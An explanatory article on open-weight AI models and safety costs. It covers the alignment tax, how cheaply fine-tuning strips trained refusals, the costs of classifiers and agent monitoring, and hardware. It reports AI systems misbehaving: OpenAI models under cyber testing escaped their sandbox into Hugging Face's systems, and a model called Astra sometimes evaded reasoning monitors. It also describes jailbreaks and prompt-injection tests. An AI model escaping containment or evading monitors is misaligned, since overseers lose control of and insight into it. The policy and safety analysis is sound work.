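# Open-weight AI models as a way around mandated safety costs

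## What does it mean to say that open weights bypass safety costs?

An AI model such as a chatbot consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. Training adjusts the weights until the program turns its inputs into useful outputs. This is the expensive step, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A phone keyboard's word suggestions work in a similar way on a tiny scale. The keyboard offers "tomorrow" after "see you" because of numbers that earlier training left in a file on the phone. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and still needs hardware to run it but does not have to repeat the training.

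A closed model's weights stay on the computers of its developer or a licensed host, and outsiders use the model, such as Anthropic's Claude, by sending it requests over the internet. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. A law firm can run such a model on its own machines without sending its clients' documents to another company. People often call these models open source, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) advises against the term because it implies that the training data and code are also public, which they often are not.

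Anyone who holds the weights can also change them. One way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small amount of data. A clinic, for instance, might fine-tune a general model on its own records so that it drafts notes in the clinic's format. Fine-tuning on different data can undo the training that taught the model to decline harmful requests.

Governments or groups of developers may want to require costly safety measures for the most capable models. If users can download a comparable model for free and run it without those measures, the requirement may constrain only those who choose to comply. How serious this problem is depends first on how much the safety measures cost.

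### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is what a developer or user gives up, in money, time or capability, to have a safer model instead of the best unsafe alternative. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gives an everyday example in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with cautious restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate uses. A user with a harmless picture in mind could turn instead to Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, which launched with fewer restrictions, and both saw wider adoption. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other respects. (One of them is relevant here: anyone could download the weights of Stable Diffusion.)

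The idea predates the term's popularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 page *aligning adds time* compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, while the other takes every possible shortcut. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. He based this partly on examples from ordinary engineering, such as the nearly bug-free code that NASA has written for some projects at 100 times the cost per line.

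The forum post *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Yudkowsky with the idea and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, with spreading the term. Christiano's main contribution was to divide the possible responses into two kinds, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* traces to a talk he gave in April 2020. People can find ways to get the tax paid, either by persuading individual companies to pay it or by coordinating a whole group to pay together. Or they can reduce the tax through research that makes safe methods cheaper. The entry *alignment tax* on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this literature appears, describes the two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If it is total, aligning a system destroys all its usefulness, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none.

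Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute judged safety proposals on four criteria in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, May 2020). The first two are whether the training objective is the right one and whether the trained model really pursues it. The other two concern competition with less safe alternatives. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the procedure "without completely throwing away that lead". Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. Hubinger included these two because doing nothing is also perfectly safe, in that it causes no catastrophe, but it leaves the world where it would have been anyway.

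*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and colleagues, uses a similar criterion, under which a proposal fails if other AI systems that might exist would easily outcompete it. Those systems include downloadable ones. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* divides competitiveness into cost, performance and date. On this view, a scheme for training models to hold human values might be fairly cheap and sacrifice little capability but still arrive late because it is hard to get right.

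Leike distinguishes performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes. He suggests measuring the performance tax in computing power. If the safer model needs twice as much computation per answer to match the unaligned one, the tax is 100%. He guessed that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing its parent model, GPT-3. The alignment steps took about nine months for GPT-3, and about three once his colleagues could reuse their data and code. Current studies of the performance tax compare a safety-trained model with a counterpart without that training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) does this across languages, so that a model's general weakness in a language is not mistaken for an effect of safety training. A legal requirement can add expenses that these comparisons don't measure, such as staff to watch for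 misuse.

### Why a rule for everyone looks like the remedy

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) observes that a technique with a high tax may not find users. Suppose two companies sell access to equally capable models, and adopting a safety measure would make either one's answers 10% more expensive. Leike thinks even a tax of this size might be prohibitive, because business customers who reach a model through their own software can easily switch to another. Both companies therefore hold back, although each might prefer that both adopt the measure.

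If a law, a treaty or an industry agreement requires both companies to take the measure, the customer gains nothing by switching, and neither company loses ground to the other by paying for it. Leike likewise argues that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford significant alignment taxes unless someone enforces universal standards.

However, the cost remains. Leike notes that companies would have reasons to avoid a heavy tax even without competitors, since customers value a weaker model less and each day of delay loses some revenue. Under the requirement, someone still pays more, waits longer or gets more refusals than they otherwise would. That person has a motive to look for a model the rule doesn't cover, so the remedy depends on there being no such model, or none good enough.

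### The bypass argument

Open-weight models may be exactly this outside option. The argument has four premises.

1. The safety requirement costs something.
2. Whoever holds a model's weights can escape some of that cost.
3. Open-weight models reach any given capability after a lag, that is, some time after a closed model first reaches it.
4. Nobody can cheaply stop the release of these models or their use.

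The requirement therefore binds at a given capability only for about as long as open models take to catch up, and its cost cannot greatly exceed the value of the closed models' lead.

The claim about time concerns the lag *L* between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. During the lag, anyone who wants the capability must get it from a developer who bears the requirement. After that, they can download it. The requirement still applies to the more advanced capabilities that closed models have reached in the meantime. It therefore covers the range of capabilities between the best open-weight model and the frontier (the highest capability of any publicly known model), and this range moves up as models improve.

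On any given day, a user can choose the best closed model, which carries the cost of the requirement, or an open-weight model, which trails it by the lag *L* but doesn't carry that cost. This choice limits how high the cost can go, because users will leave the closed model unless its extra capability is worth more to them than the cost. Delay has a similar limit. If a requirement held back every closed release by more than *L*, and open-weight developers kept their pace, the open-weight model would arrive first. This reasoning is close to Hubinger's training competitiveness, but with a different rival. He asked how much of one team's lead over other teams safety could use up. Here the lead is the one that everyone under the requirement has over the models anyone can download.

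The word "some" in premise 2 restricts the conclusion. A user who downloads a model still needs hardware to run it and people to maintain it, and the argument does not cover any safety cost that stays with the model after the download.

### Two routes around the requirement

There are two ways of escaping the cost, which discussions of open weights often conflate. One is to remove the safety measures. A developer complies with the requirement, trains its model to refuse harmful requests and then publishes the weights. A downstream developer, meaning someone who modifies or builds on another party's model, fine-tunes the refusals away, with "minimal cost and effort" according to Özcan and colleagues. Measures that work only while the developer hosts the model, such as filtering requests or banning users, do not need to be removed because they are not part of the published weights. The *Frontier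 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes these measures as largely unavailable after release, and notes that a later fix works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training by accident.

The other route is to use a model whose developer never did the required safety work. That developer may work in a country without the requirement, have stayed out of the agreement, or judge the risk differently. As Özcan and colleagues described the situation in mid-2025, one company might consider a model too dangerous for open release, while another could publish it "with minimal evaluation". The user then has few or no safeguards to remove. This route also saves the developer the money and time that testing and safety training take. When safeguards are removed from a model that already has them,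 both have already been spent.

A countermeasure that works against one route may not affect the other. A safeguard that survived fine-tuning would prevent removal, but a developer who declines to pay for safety would presumably not install it. Extending the requirement to every developer would deal with non-payment but leave removal as easy as before, unless the rule also covered the publication of weights. With removal, the lag lasts until a complying developer publishes weights at the capability in question, and a rule could in principle postpone that date. With non-payment, it lasts until a developer outside the requirement catches up.

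### What would refute each premise

The first three premises are empirical. Premise 1 would fail if safer models cost nothing extra, or if users preferred them. Some results on early language models suggest this. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that modest alignment measures did not compromise the performance of large models. Leike reports that human raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (roughly, weights) to the base GPT-3 model with 175 billion. When people prefer the safer model, the tax is negative and nobody has a reason to escape it. He adds that this comparison leaves out content restrictions and other safety mitigations, which may carry their own tax. A legal requirement would probably concern such measures.

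Premise 2 would fail if removing the safeguards from released weights cost more than it saved the user, and it would matter less if few people bothered to remove them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes this possibility in its model of release decisions, where sophisticated adversaries remove the default safeguards but the defaults still deter some casual misuse.

Premise 3 generalises from past models. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) finds that open-weight models perform comparably to closed models from earlier periods, while closed models stay ahead within each generation. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated the lag at less than a year. This pattern could end if training became too expensive for companies that give their models away, or if those companies started to keep their best models closed. If open-weight models stopped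 short of the capabilities that the requirement is meant to govern, the premise would be false for those capabilities.

Premise 4 is mainly political, although it has a technical core. Nobody can recall every copy of a published file, as Bengio and colleagues point out, although taking a model off the large hosting sites does hinder casual users. Political will determines what governments would do before publication or against use afterwards, and what they would give up to do it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. To address this, it recommends adding checks built into hardware and institutional oversight to software safeguards.

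Commey's model helps show what it would take to refute premise 4. When a developer denies people a model, they may get a substitute by developing one independently, by theft or leakage, by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), through an intermediary's access, or from a foreign release. If these channels are independent and channel *j* delivers at a constant rate λ*ⱼ* per year, the rates add up, and the expected wait is 1/(λ₁ + λ₂ + …) years. With five channels at an invented rate of 0.2 each, the expected wait is one year. Closing one channel completely extends it to 15 months, and closing four extends it to five years. A government or coalition that wanted to prove the premise wrong would therefore have to close most of the channels together and be willing to accept the burden of doing so.

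## Which safety costs does a downloaded model escape?

A developer pays for some safety measures before it publishes a model's weights. These may include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests and testing what the model can do. Other measures, such as a filter that checks every request, cost money each time a person uses the model, but only if someone runs them.

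The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* separates safeguards inside the model from those around it. If a model was trained without material on biological weapons, the downloaded copy lacks that knowledge too. Content filters and identity checks are not part of the weights, so a downloader can run the model without them.

| Safety cost | Who pays, and when | What a downloader bears or inherits | Can a downloader undo the measure? |
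|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Developer, before training | Pays nothing; inherits the gaps in the model's knowledge | Only by teaching the model the missing material |
| Safety training | Developer, before release | Pays nothing; inherits the trained behaviour | Yes, by fine-tuning |
| Testing and delay | Developer pays and users wait, before release | Waits only as long as this model's developer did; benefits from any problems it fixed | Nothing to undo |
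| Securing the weights and research systems | Developer, during training and for as long as the weights stay secret | Pays nothing; must secure their own computers | Publication has already ended the secrecy |
| Filters, monitoring and identity checks | Host and users, during use | Escapes all of it | Yes, by deleting them or never installing them |
| Useful requests wrongly refused | User, during use | Escapes refusals that come from filters; inherits those that come from training | Yes, by fine-tuning |
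| Legal liability | Whoever the law holds responsible, after harm | May still bear it | No, but an anonymous user may avoid it |

### Costs that come before release

Some of the safety work done before release costs little. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of filtering training data that used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The method also removed many harmless documents that the model could have been trained on. The model's resulting ignorance of the filtered material may be one of the more durable safeguards for released weights. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests that most of the cost of developing safety training doesn't grow with the size of the model, so it would be a smaller share of the budget for a larger model.

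Delays and security measures can cost much more. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for offensive cyber skills broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for download. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company also isolated its research systems more strictly, at what it called "great cost and delays" to its research.

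OpenAI shifted some of the affected computing power to other uses. On 7 August it concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and moved Astra into more secure environments. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the computing allocated to models of Astra's class fell 59.2% in the following week, while the allocation to other classes rose 17.2%. These percentages have different bases, so we can't tell from them how much of the lost work OpenAI replaced. But they suggest that part of the burden of delay was a change in what researchers could work on.

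A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can spend less on keeping them secret. However, it still needs to isolate the model during training, because isolation also protects outsiders from the model. After the download, isolating the model becomes the responsibility of whoever runs it, and they can choose not to do it.

Liability is the safety cost most likely to still apply after someone downloads a model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that those who modify models range from individuals to large corporations and are spread around the world. They consider clarifying how tort law, which lets people who suffer harm sue for compensation, applies to this group, but warn that this may not be enough. A patient can sue a hospital that modifies a model, because it has an address and assets, but it is much harder to sue someone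 who releases a modified model under a false name.

### What a filter costs

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for one safety measure that works only while a developer hosts the model. Its Constitutional Classifiers try to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions it would normally refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two models that work alongside the main one. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the reply as it appears and cuts it off if it looks harmful. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules. For instance, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid helping to purify restricted chemicals.

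The prototype was far too strict for a commercial product, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to less than 5%. Sharma and colleagues estimated that its classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs, based on a random sample of real queries and estimated costs per unit of text.

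On 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Wrongful refusals increase as the method covers more topics. Their rate was about 1.74% when it covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computation the checks need by reusing work the main model already does. As Claude writes an answer, it produces a large set of internal numbers at every step. A probe, a simple formula applied to these numbers, estimates whether the exchange is harmful with almost no extra computation. If the estimate is high enough, a larger classifier examines the request and the reply together. In a background trial on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent only about 5.5% of the traffic to the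 larger classifier.

The new system's checks used 3.5% as much computing as the earlier design's. If the earlier overhead was 23.7%, the new one would be about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure, roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0. Testers paid to attack the new system also found fewer serious weaknesses, about 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the earlier design.

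The improvement in refusals is less clear. The new system flagged 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original system. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the earlier design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, which would make the drop just under a third. Much of the 87% may come from other changes, such as the threshold for refusal.

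These averages also don't show differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, and the later probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The system might therefore affect a toxicologist much more often than a novelist.

None of this applies to a local copy of a model. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, the file would include neither the larger classifier nor the probe, even though the probe relies on Claude's internal numbers. Anthropic could add both to the download, but a user could run the model without them. That would eliminate the computing overhead and the classifiers' wrongful refusals. Refusals that come from Claude's own training would remain until someone removed them.

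For most users, escaping the classifiers now saves about $1 in every $100 of computing and avoids one refusal in every 2,000 requests. That is hardly worth the trouble of setting up a server. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon has much more to gain, because the classifiers exist to block those requests.

### Restraining the user and serving the user

People often use "safety" to mean both safeguards against misuse and training that makes a model follow its user's intentions. Only the safeguards give users a reason to remove them, because they protect others by preventing users from doing something they want to do. The training makes the model better at the job the user has given it.

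Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, make a related distinction between direct alignment, which is whether an AI system achieves its operator's goals, and social alignment, which concerns its effects on larger groups or society, including harm to people who had no say in its use. They argue that direct alignment problems mainly call for better engineering. Social alignment problems usually come from a conflict between what one person wants and what is good for the group, so someone has to set and enforce rules.

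If they are right, open weights threaten measures that protect strangers from a model's users much more than training that serves those users. InstructGPT had training that serves users, and OpenAI's customers preferred it to its unaligned parent. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* adds that most of them would probably still have preferred it if the older kind of model had been able to use much more computing per answer. A developer outside a safety requirement would have commercial reasons to do this sort of training anyway, but much less reason to pay for measures that protect strangers from its customers.

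The distinction is easier to test on particular users.

#### A criminal

Someone who wants to break into company networks needs a model that understands instructions and keeps working towards a goal, so they have good reason to remove its refusals but not the training that makes it obedient. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

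A criminal could instead try to jailbreak a closed model, but this can make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that break a request into pieces and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, but scored 32.3% and 49% with the jailbreaks. A criminal running a local copy without refusals doesn't need these jailbreaks.

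The distinction holds here, but it isn't reassuring. Training a model to follow instructions reliably serves its users, but it also makes the model a better tool for crime.

#### A firm annoyed by refusals

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company's security team wanted an AI model to go through the attack logs, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading models through their developers' paid services. The services blocked the requests because their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) identifies the maker as the Chinese company Z.ai.

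Besides avoiding refusals, the team kept the attack data, and the passwords and access keys it referred to, within the company's systems. Some hosted models come with conditions on data. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI hacked Hugging Face* notes that Anthropic allows access to its Fable 5 model only if it can log interactions and have people review them. Many firms couldn't accept this for material that contains customer information.

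The account comes from a company whose business depends on open-weight models, and the company does not name the models that refused. Even so, it describes a legitimate user who ran into a safety cost and avoided it by downloading a model. The team wanted to avoid refusals for one task. It still needed a model that would analyse the malicious code as asked, and had no reason to want one that might run it.

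#### A firm running autonomous agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person approving each step. A firm might let one reorganise its customer database overnight. If the agent deletes half the records, or breaks into another company's server to finish the job, the firm has not got what it asked for, so it has its own reason to want well-aligned agents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* treats this danger separately from misuse, because a capable model could cause cyber harm without a malicious user.

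OpenAI's conduct is some evidence that holders of weights will pay for such protection. It can run its models internally without the safeguards its customers face, yet it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said that this was a cost of internal research and that customers would not be charged for it.

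When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it extended similar monitoring to all outside customers who used the model with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the computing cost significant and describes monitoring as an extra layer behind alignment training.

But this evidence is weaker than it looks. Before the break-in, OpenAI monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest, which did not include every training run with tools. It extended the monitoring only after its models attacked another company. OpenAI also has a reputation to protect and regulators watching it. A small firm with a downloaded model might never learn that its agent had caused harm elsewhere, and might reasonably expect that nobody would trace the harm back to it.

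### Oversight that slows an agent

Oversight of agents belongs partly to both kinds of safety, because it prevents mistakes that would hurt the operator but also restrains the operator when the victims would be other people. It also interrupts work. If OpenAI's monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, for example, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't.

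Whether an operator keeps such a measure depends on who would bear the damage. Suppose oversight costs *c* a year and lowers the annual chance of a serious unauthorised act by *p*. Such an act would cost the operator *d* and other people *e*. An operator who cares only about money keeps the oversight if *c* is less than *pd*, but society as a whole benefits from it if *c* is less than *p*(*d* + *e*). If *c* is between these two values, the operator will drop oversight that is worth its cost to society.

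For example, a firm spends $100,000 a year on computing for its agents, and monitoring at OpenAI's rate adds $20,000. All the numbers except OpenAI's rate are invented. Monitoring lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident by one percentage point, and an incident would cost the firm $1 million and outsiders $5 million. Monitoring therefore saves the firm an expected $10,000 a year, half its cost, so the firm switches it off. But monitoring would save the firm and outsiders together an expected $60,000 a year, three times its cost.

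A hosted service can make monitoring a condition of access, but a firm that downloads the weights decides for itself whether to monitor. Liability could correct this by making the firm pay for harm to outsiders, but only if the people harmed can identify the firm and it has enough money to pay them. If the firm could pay no more than $1.5 million in total, its expected saving from monitoring would be at most $15,000, and it would still switch the monitoring off.

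Running an agent in an isolated environment protects the operator's files but also keeps the agent from using tools that might help it. Asking a person to approve each payment prevents expensive errors but takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. An operator will probably keep the approval step for large payments from its own account, but it has less reason to require approval for emails the agent sends to strangers.

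Readable reasoning is a less obvious case. Many models write out intermediate steps before they act, and monitors check this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. A developer might have to give up some capability to keep this reasoning informative. An operator who monitors its agents would benefit from the more informative reasoning, but one who doesn't would notice only that the model was weaker.

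## How cheaply can safeguards be removed from released weights?

Unlike filters and monitoring, a model's trained refusals come with the weights. Removing the refusals takes some money, time and skill. The bypass argument depends on this expense and effort being small compared with what the user gains.

### Money, time and skill

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, says that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models quickly and cheaply. A small amount of further training can, within minutes, undo even training designed to resist tampering. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second update to their *International AI Safety Report*, reach a similar conclusion and call the techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models immature.

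*The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that researchers compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. This is the clearest price, though it comes from an old, closed model rather than one with released weights. A larger, newer model would probably cost more to alter, but even a hundredfold increase would keep the price below $20.

Lack of skill is more of an obstacle than cost. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will have neither the ability nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and worry mainly about highly motivated malicious users. However, only one person has to alter a model before others can use it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* notes that Hugging Face already offers thousands of altered copies of advanced models, so later users only have to find and download one. If someone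 spent $1,000 on altering a model and a thousand people used the result, the cost would be $1 per user.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes an exchange with a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told the model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and it answered. The exchange shows that the refusals were gone, but not that the answer was correct or that a beginner could have used it.

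Safeguards are cheap to remove because refusal training changes a model's responses far more than the knowledge stored in its weights. A model trained to refuse requests for instructions on making a poison may still have learned the chemistry from its training data, so someone who removes the refusal doesn't have to teach it that chemistry.

### The American assessment of GLM-5.2

The benefit of removing a model's refusals depends on how often the model refuses and how capable it is. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, examined both for GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face's security team used after the July break-in. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July.

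CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers without adding any filters, as a user who hosts the model might. It compared GLM-5.2 with other Chinese open-weight models and with American closed models. For the safeguard tests, the American models had the same protections as their public versions. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of three leading American models without external safeguards, so that blocked requests would not lower their scores.

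In one safeguard test, CAISI gave the models 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, all with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, with or without a publicly known jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

The result was very different when the malicious purpose was less obvious. In ten longer tasks, CAISI asked the models to develop working attacks on known software flaws, over as many as 300 messages. GLM-5.2 never refused, so someone who wanted this kind of help would have had no refusals to remove.

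In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. Its answers also contained more relevant detail than the American models' did. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were accurate.

All these results come from prompting the original model. CAISI did not test copies whose trained refusals had been removed, so it describes its findings as a lower bound. A low compliance rate for the unmodified model is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could get from it because, as CAISI notes, a user who hosts the model can get around its safeguards however well they resist jailbreaks.

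CAISI also tested protection against attackers who hide instructions in an email, calendar event or document to make an agent obey them instead of its user. Users would want to keep this protection. None of 31 publicly available attacks of this kind succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones.

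CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model when it came out. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as capable at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. CAISI based the overall comparison on 15 benchmarks and 35 models. It gave each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumed that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

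GLM-5.2 was still well behind the best closed models at attacking software. On a wider set of 41 software flaws, it completed 21.4% of the possible steps towards a working attack, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Z.ai had placed its model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test kept private so that developers could not train on the answers.

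### OpenAI's worst-case test

Someone with more money and expertise could remove refusals and also train the model to be better at the harmful task. In August 2025, OpenAI published a test of this alongside gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019.

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) examines how dangerous gpt-oss could become in the hands of a capable adversary. OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, then compared them with other companies' open-weight models and with closed models on tests of severe risks.

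The peer-reviewed version, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, reports that the altered gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered. The altered versions also stayed below the "High" capability level in OpenAI's safety framework, at which the company requires stronger safeguards.

METR (2025), an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and noted that the experiments covered two of the three kinds of risk that OpenAI's framework tracks. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI's study therefore supports only the claim that the company tried hard to make this model dangerous in two fields and did not reach its own threshold.

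That claim may still be true of gpt-oss, but people can now download stronger models. GLM-5.2 performs at about the level of closed models released months after the study. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is more capable still. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company published the model's weights on 27 July 2026. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on one benchmark and second only to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work by agents. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* acknowledges that the model trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Even so, Kimi K3 is strong enough that the finding that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 offers no reassurance about it.

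The finding could also become less accurate for gpt-oss itself, because a developer's worst-case test can only include the tools the developer has at the time. An agent's performance depends partly on the software and tools around the model, which people can improve after the weights are public. In one experiment in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, better software of this kind raised a leading model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

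OpenAI's approach of testing maliciously altered versions of its model has held up better than its conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute calls such tests a crucial step before an open-weight release. A developer that tests only the version it plans to publish doesn't learn what a determined user could turn it into.

### What it takes to run the model

After removing the safeguards, the user still has to run the model, and the largest models are expensive to run. The main difficulty is memory, because to answer at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing.

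Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot stores most of them in a compressed format that takes about half a byte each. The calculation is simple:

- 2.8 trillion weights × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or about 1,400 GB.
- 1,400 GB ÷ 80 GB per accelerator = 17.5, so the user needs 18 accelerators.

The real file is somewhat larger, at about 1,560 GB according to Lambda, a company that rents out AI hardware. Holding it would take 20 such accelerators, plus spare memory for the text the model is processing.

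Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights, or just under 4%, for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. This greatly reduces the computing needed for an answer, but it doesn't reduce the memory in the same way, because the model uses different weights for different tokens and the user can't know in advance which ones.

Running the model takes fewer accelerators if each has more memory. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report on Hugging Face, describes running it on two servers with eight accelerators each. Loading the weights leaves about 700 GB of the servers' combined 2,256 GB of memory free. NVIDIA (2026) tested Kimi K3 on eight of its newer GB300 accelerators.

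The model OpenAI tested in 2025 needs much less hardware. The larger version of gpt-oss has roughly 120 billion weights, so at half a byte each it needs about 60 GB and fits on one 80 GB accelerator. A hobbyist with a large budget might own one, but very few individuals own two servers full of accelerators.

They can rent accelerators, however, as CAISI did to test GLM-5.2. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour each, sixteen would cost $1,152 a day. That would deter someone who was merely curious, but probably not a criminal group expecting to extort millions from a company.

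A user who doesn't need an altered copy can run the model more cheaply by paying a company that already hosts it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* lists Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A task with a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $4.50. The company shares its accelerators among many customers, so nobody has to pay for them to sit idle.

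Someone who runs a private copy for a single task at a time loses this advantage. The same paper reports that the hosted model produces 32.9 tokens of output per second, or about 118,000 an hour, which costs about $1.78 at the hosted price. At the same speed, a private copy on the sixteen rented accelerators would cost $48 an hour, or 27 times as much. The hosted figure excludes the charge for input, which can be substantial. An operator who ran many agents at once could split the rent among them and remove much of the difference.

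The two kinds of renting also differ in who controls the safeguards. A company that hosts Kimi K3 for customers can filter their requests and close their accounts, which could bring back some of the safety costs that a downloader avoids. A customer who rents only the accelerators chooses which copy to load and whether to add filters. The cloud company may know who is paying without knowing what the model is doing.

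Hardware is a barrier for an individual who wants a private copy of the largest models, but that barrier is falling for any given level of capability. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. People can already run compressed versions of smaller open-weight models on consumer hardware. Someone who can't afford to run Kimi K3 may only have to wait until a smaller model can do the same task.

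Users of closed models also pay for accelerators, through subscriptions and usage charges. For a company that keeps its own accelerators busy, the relevant comparison is between the cost of running its own model and the price of buying the same work from a closed developer.

### Can't people break closed models too?

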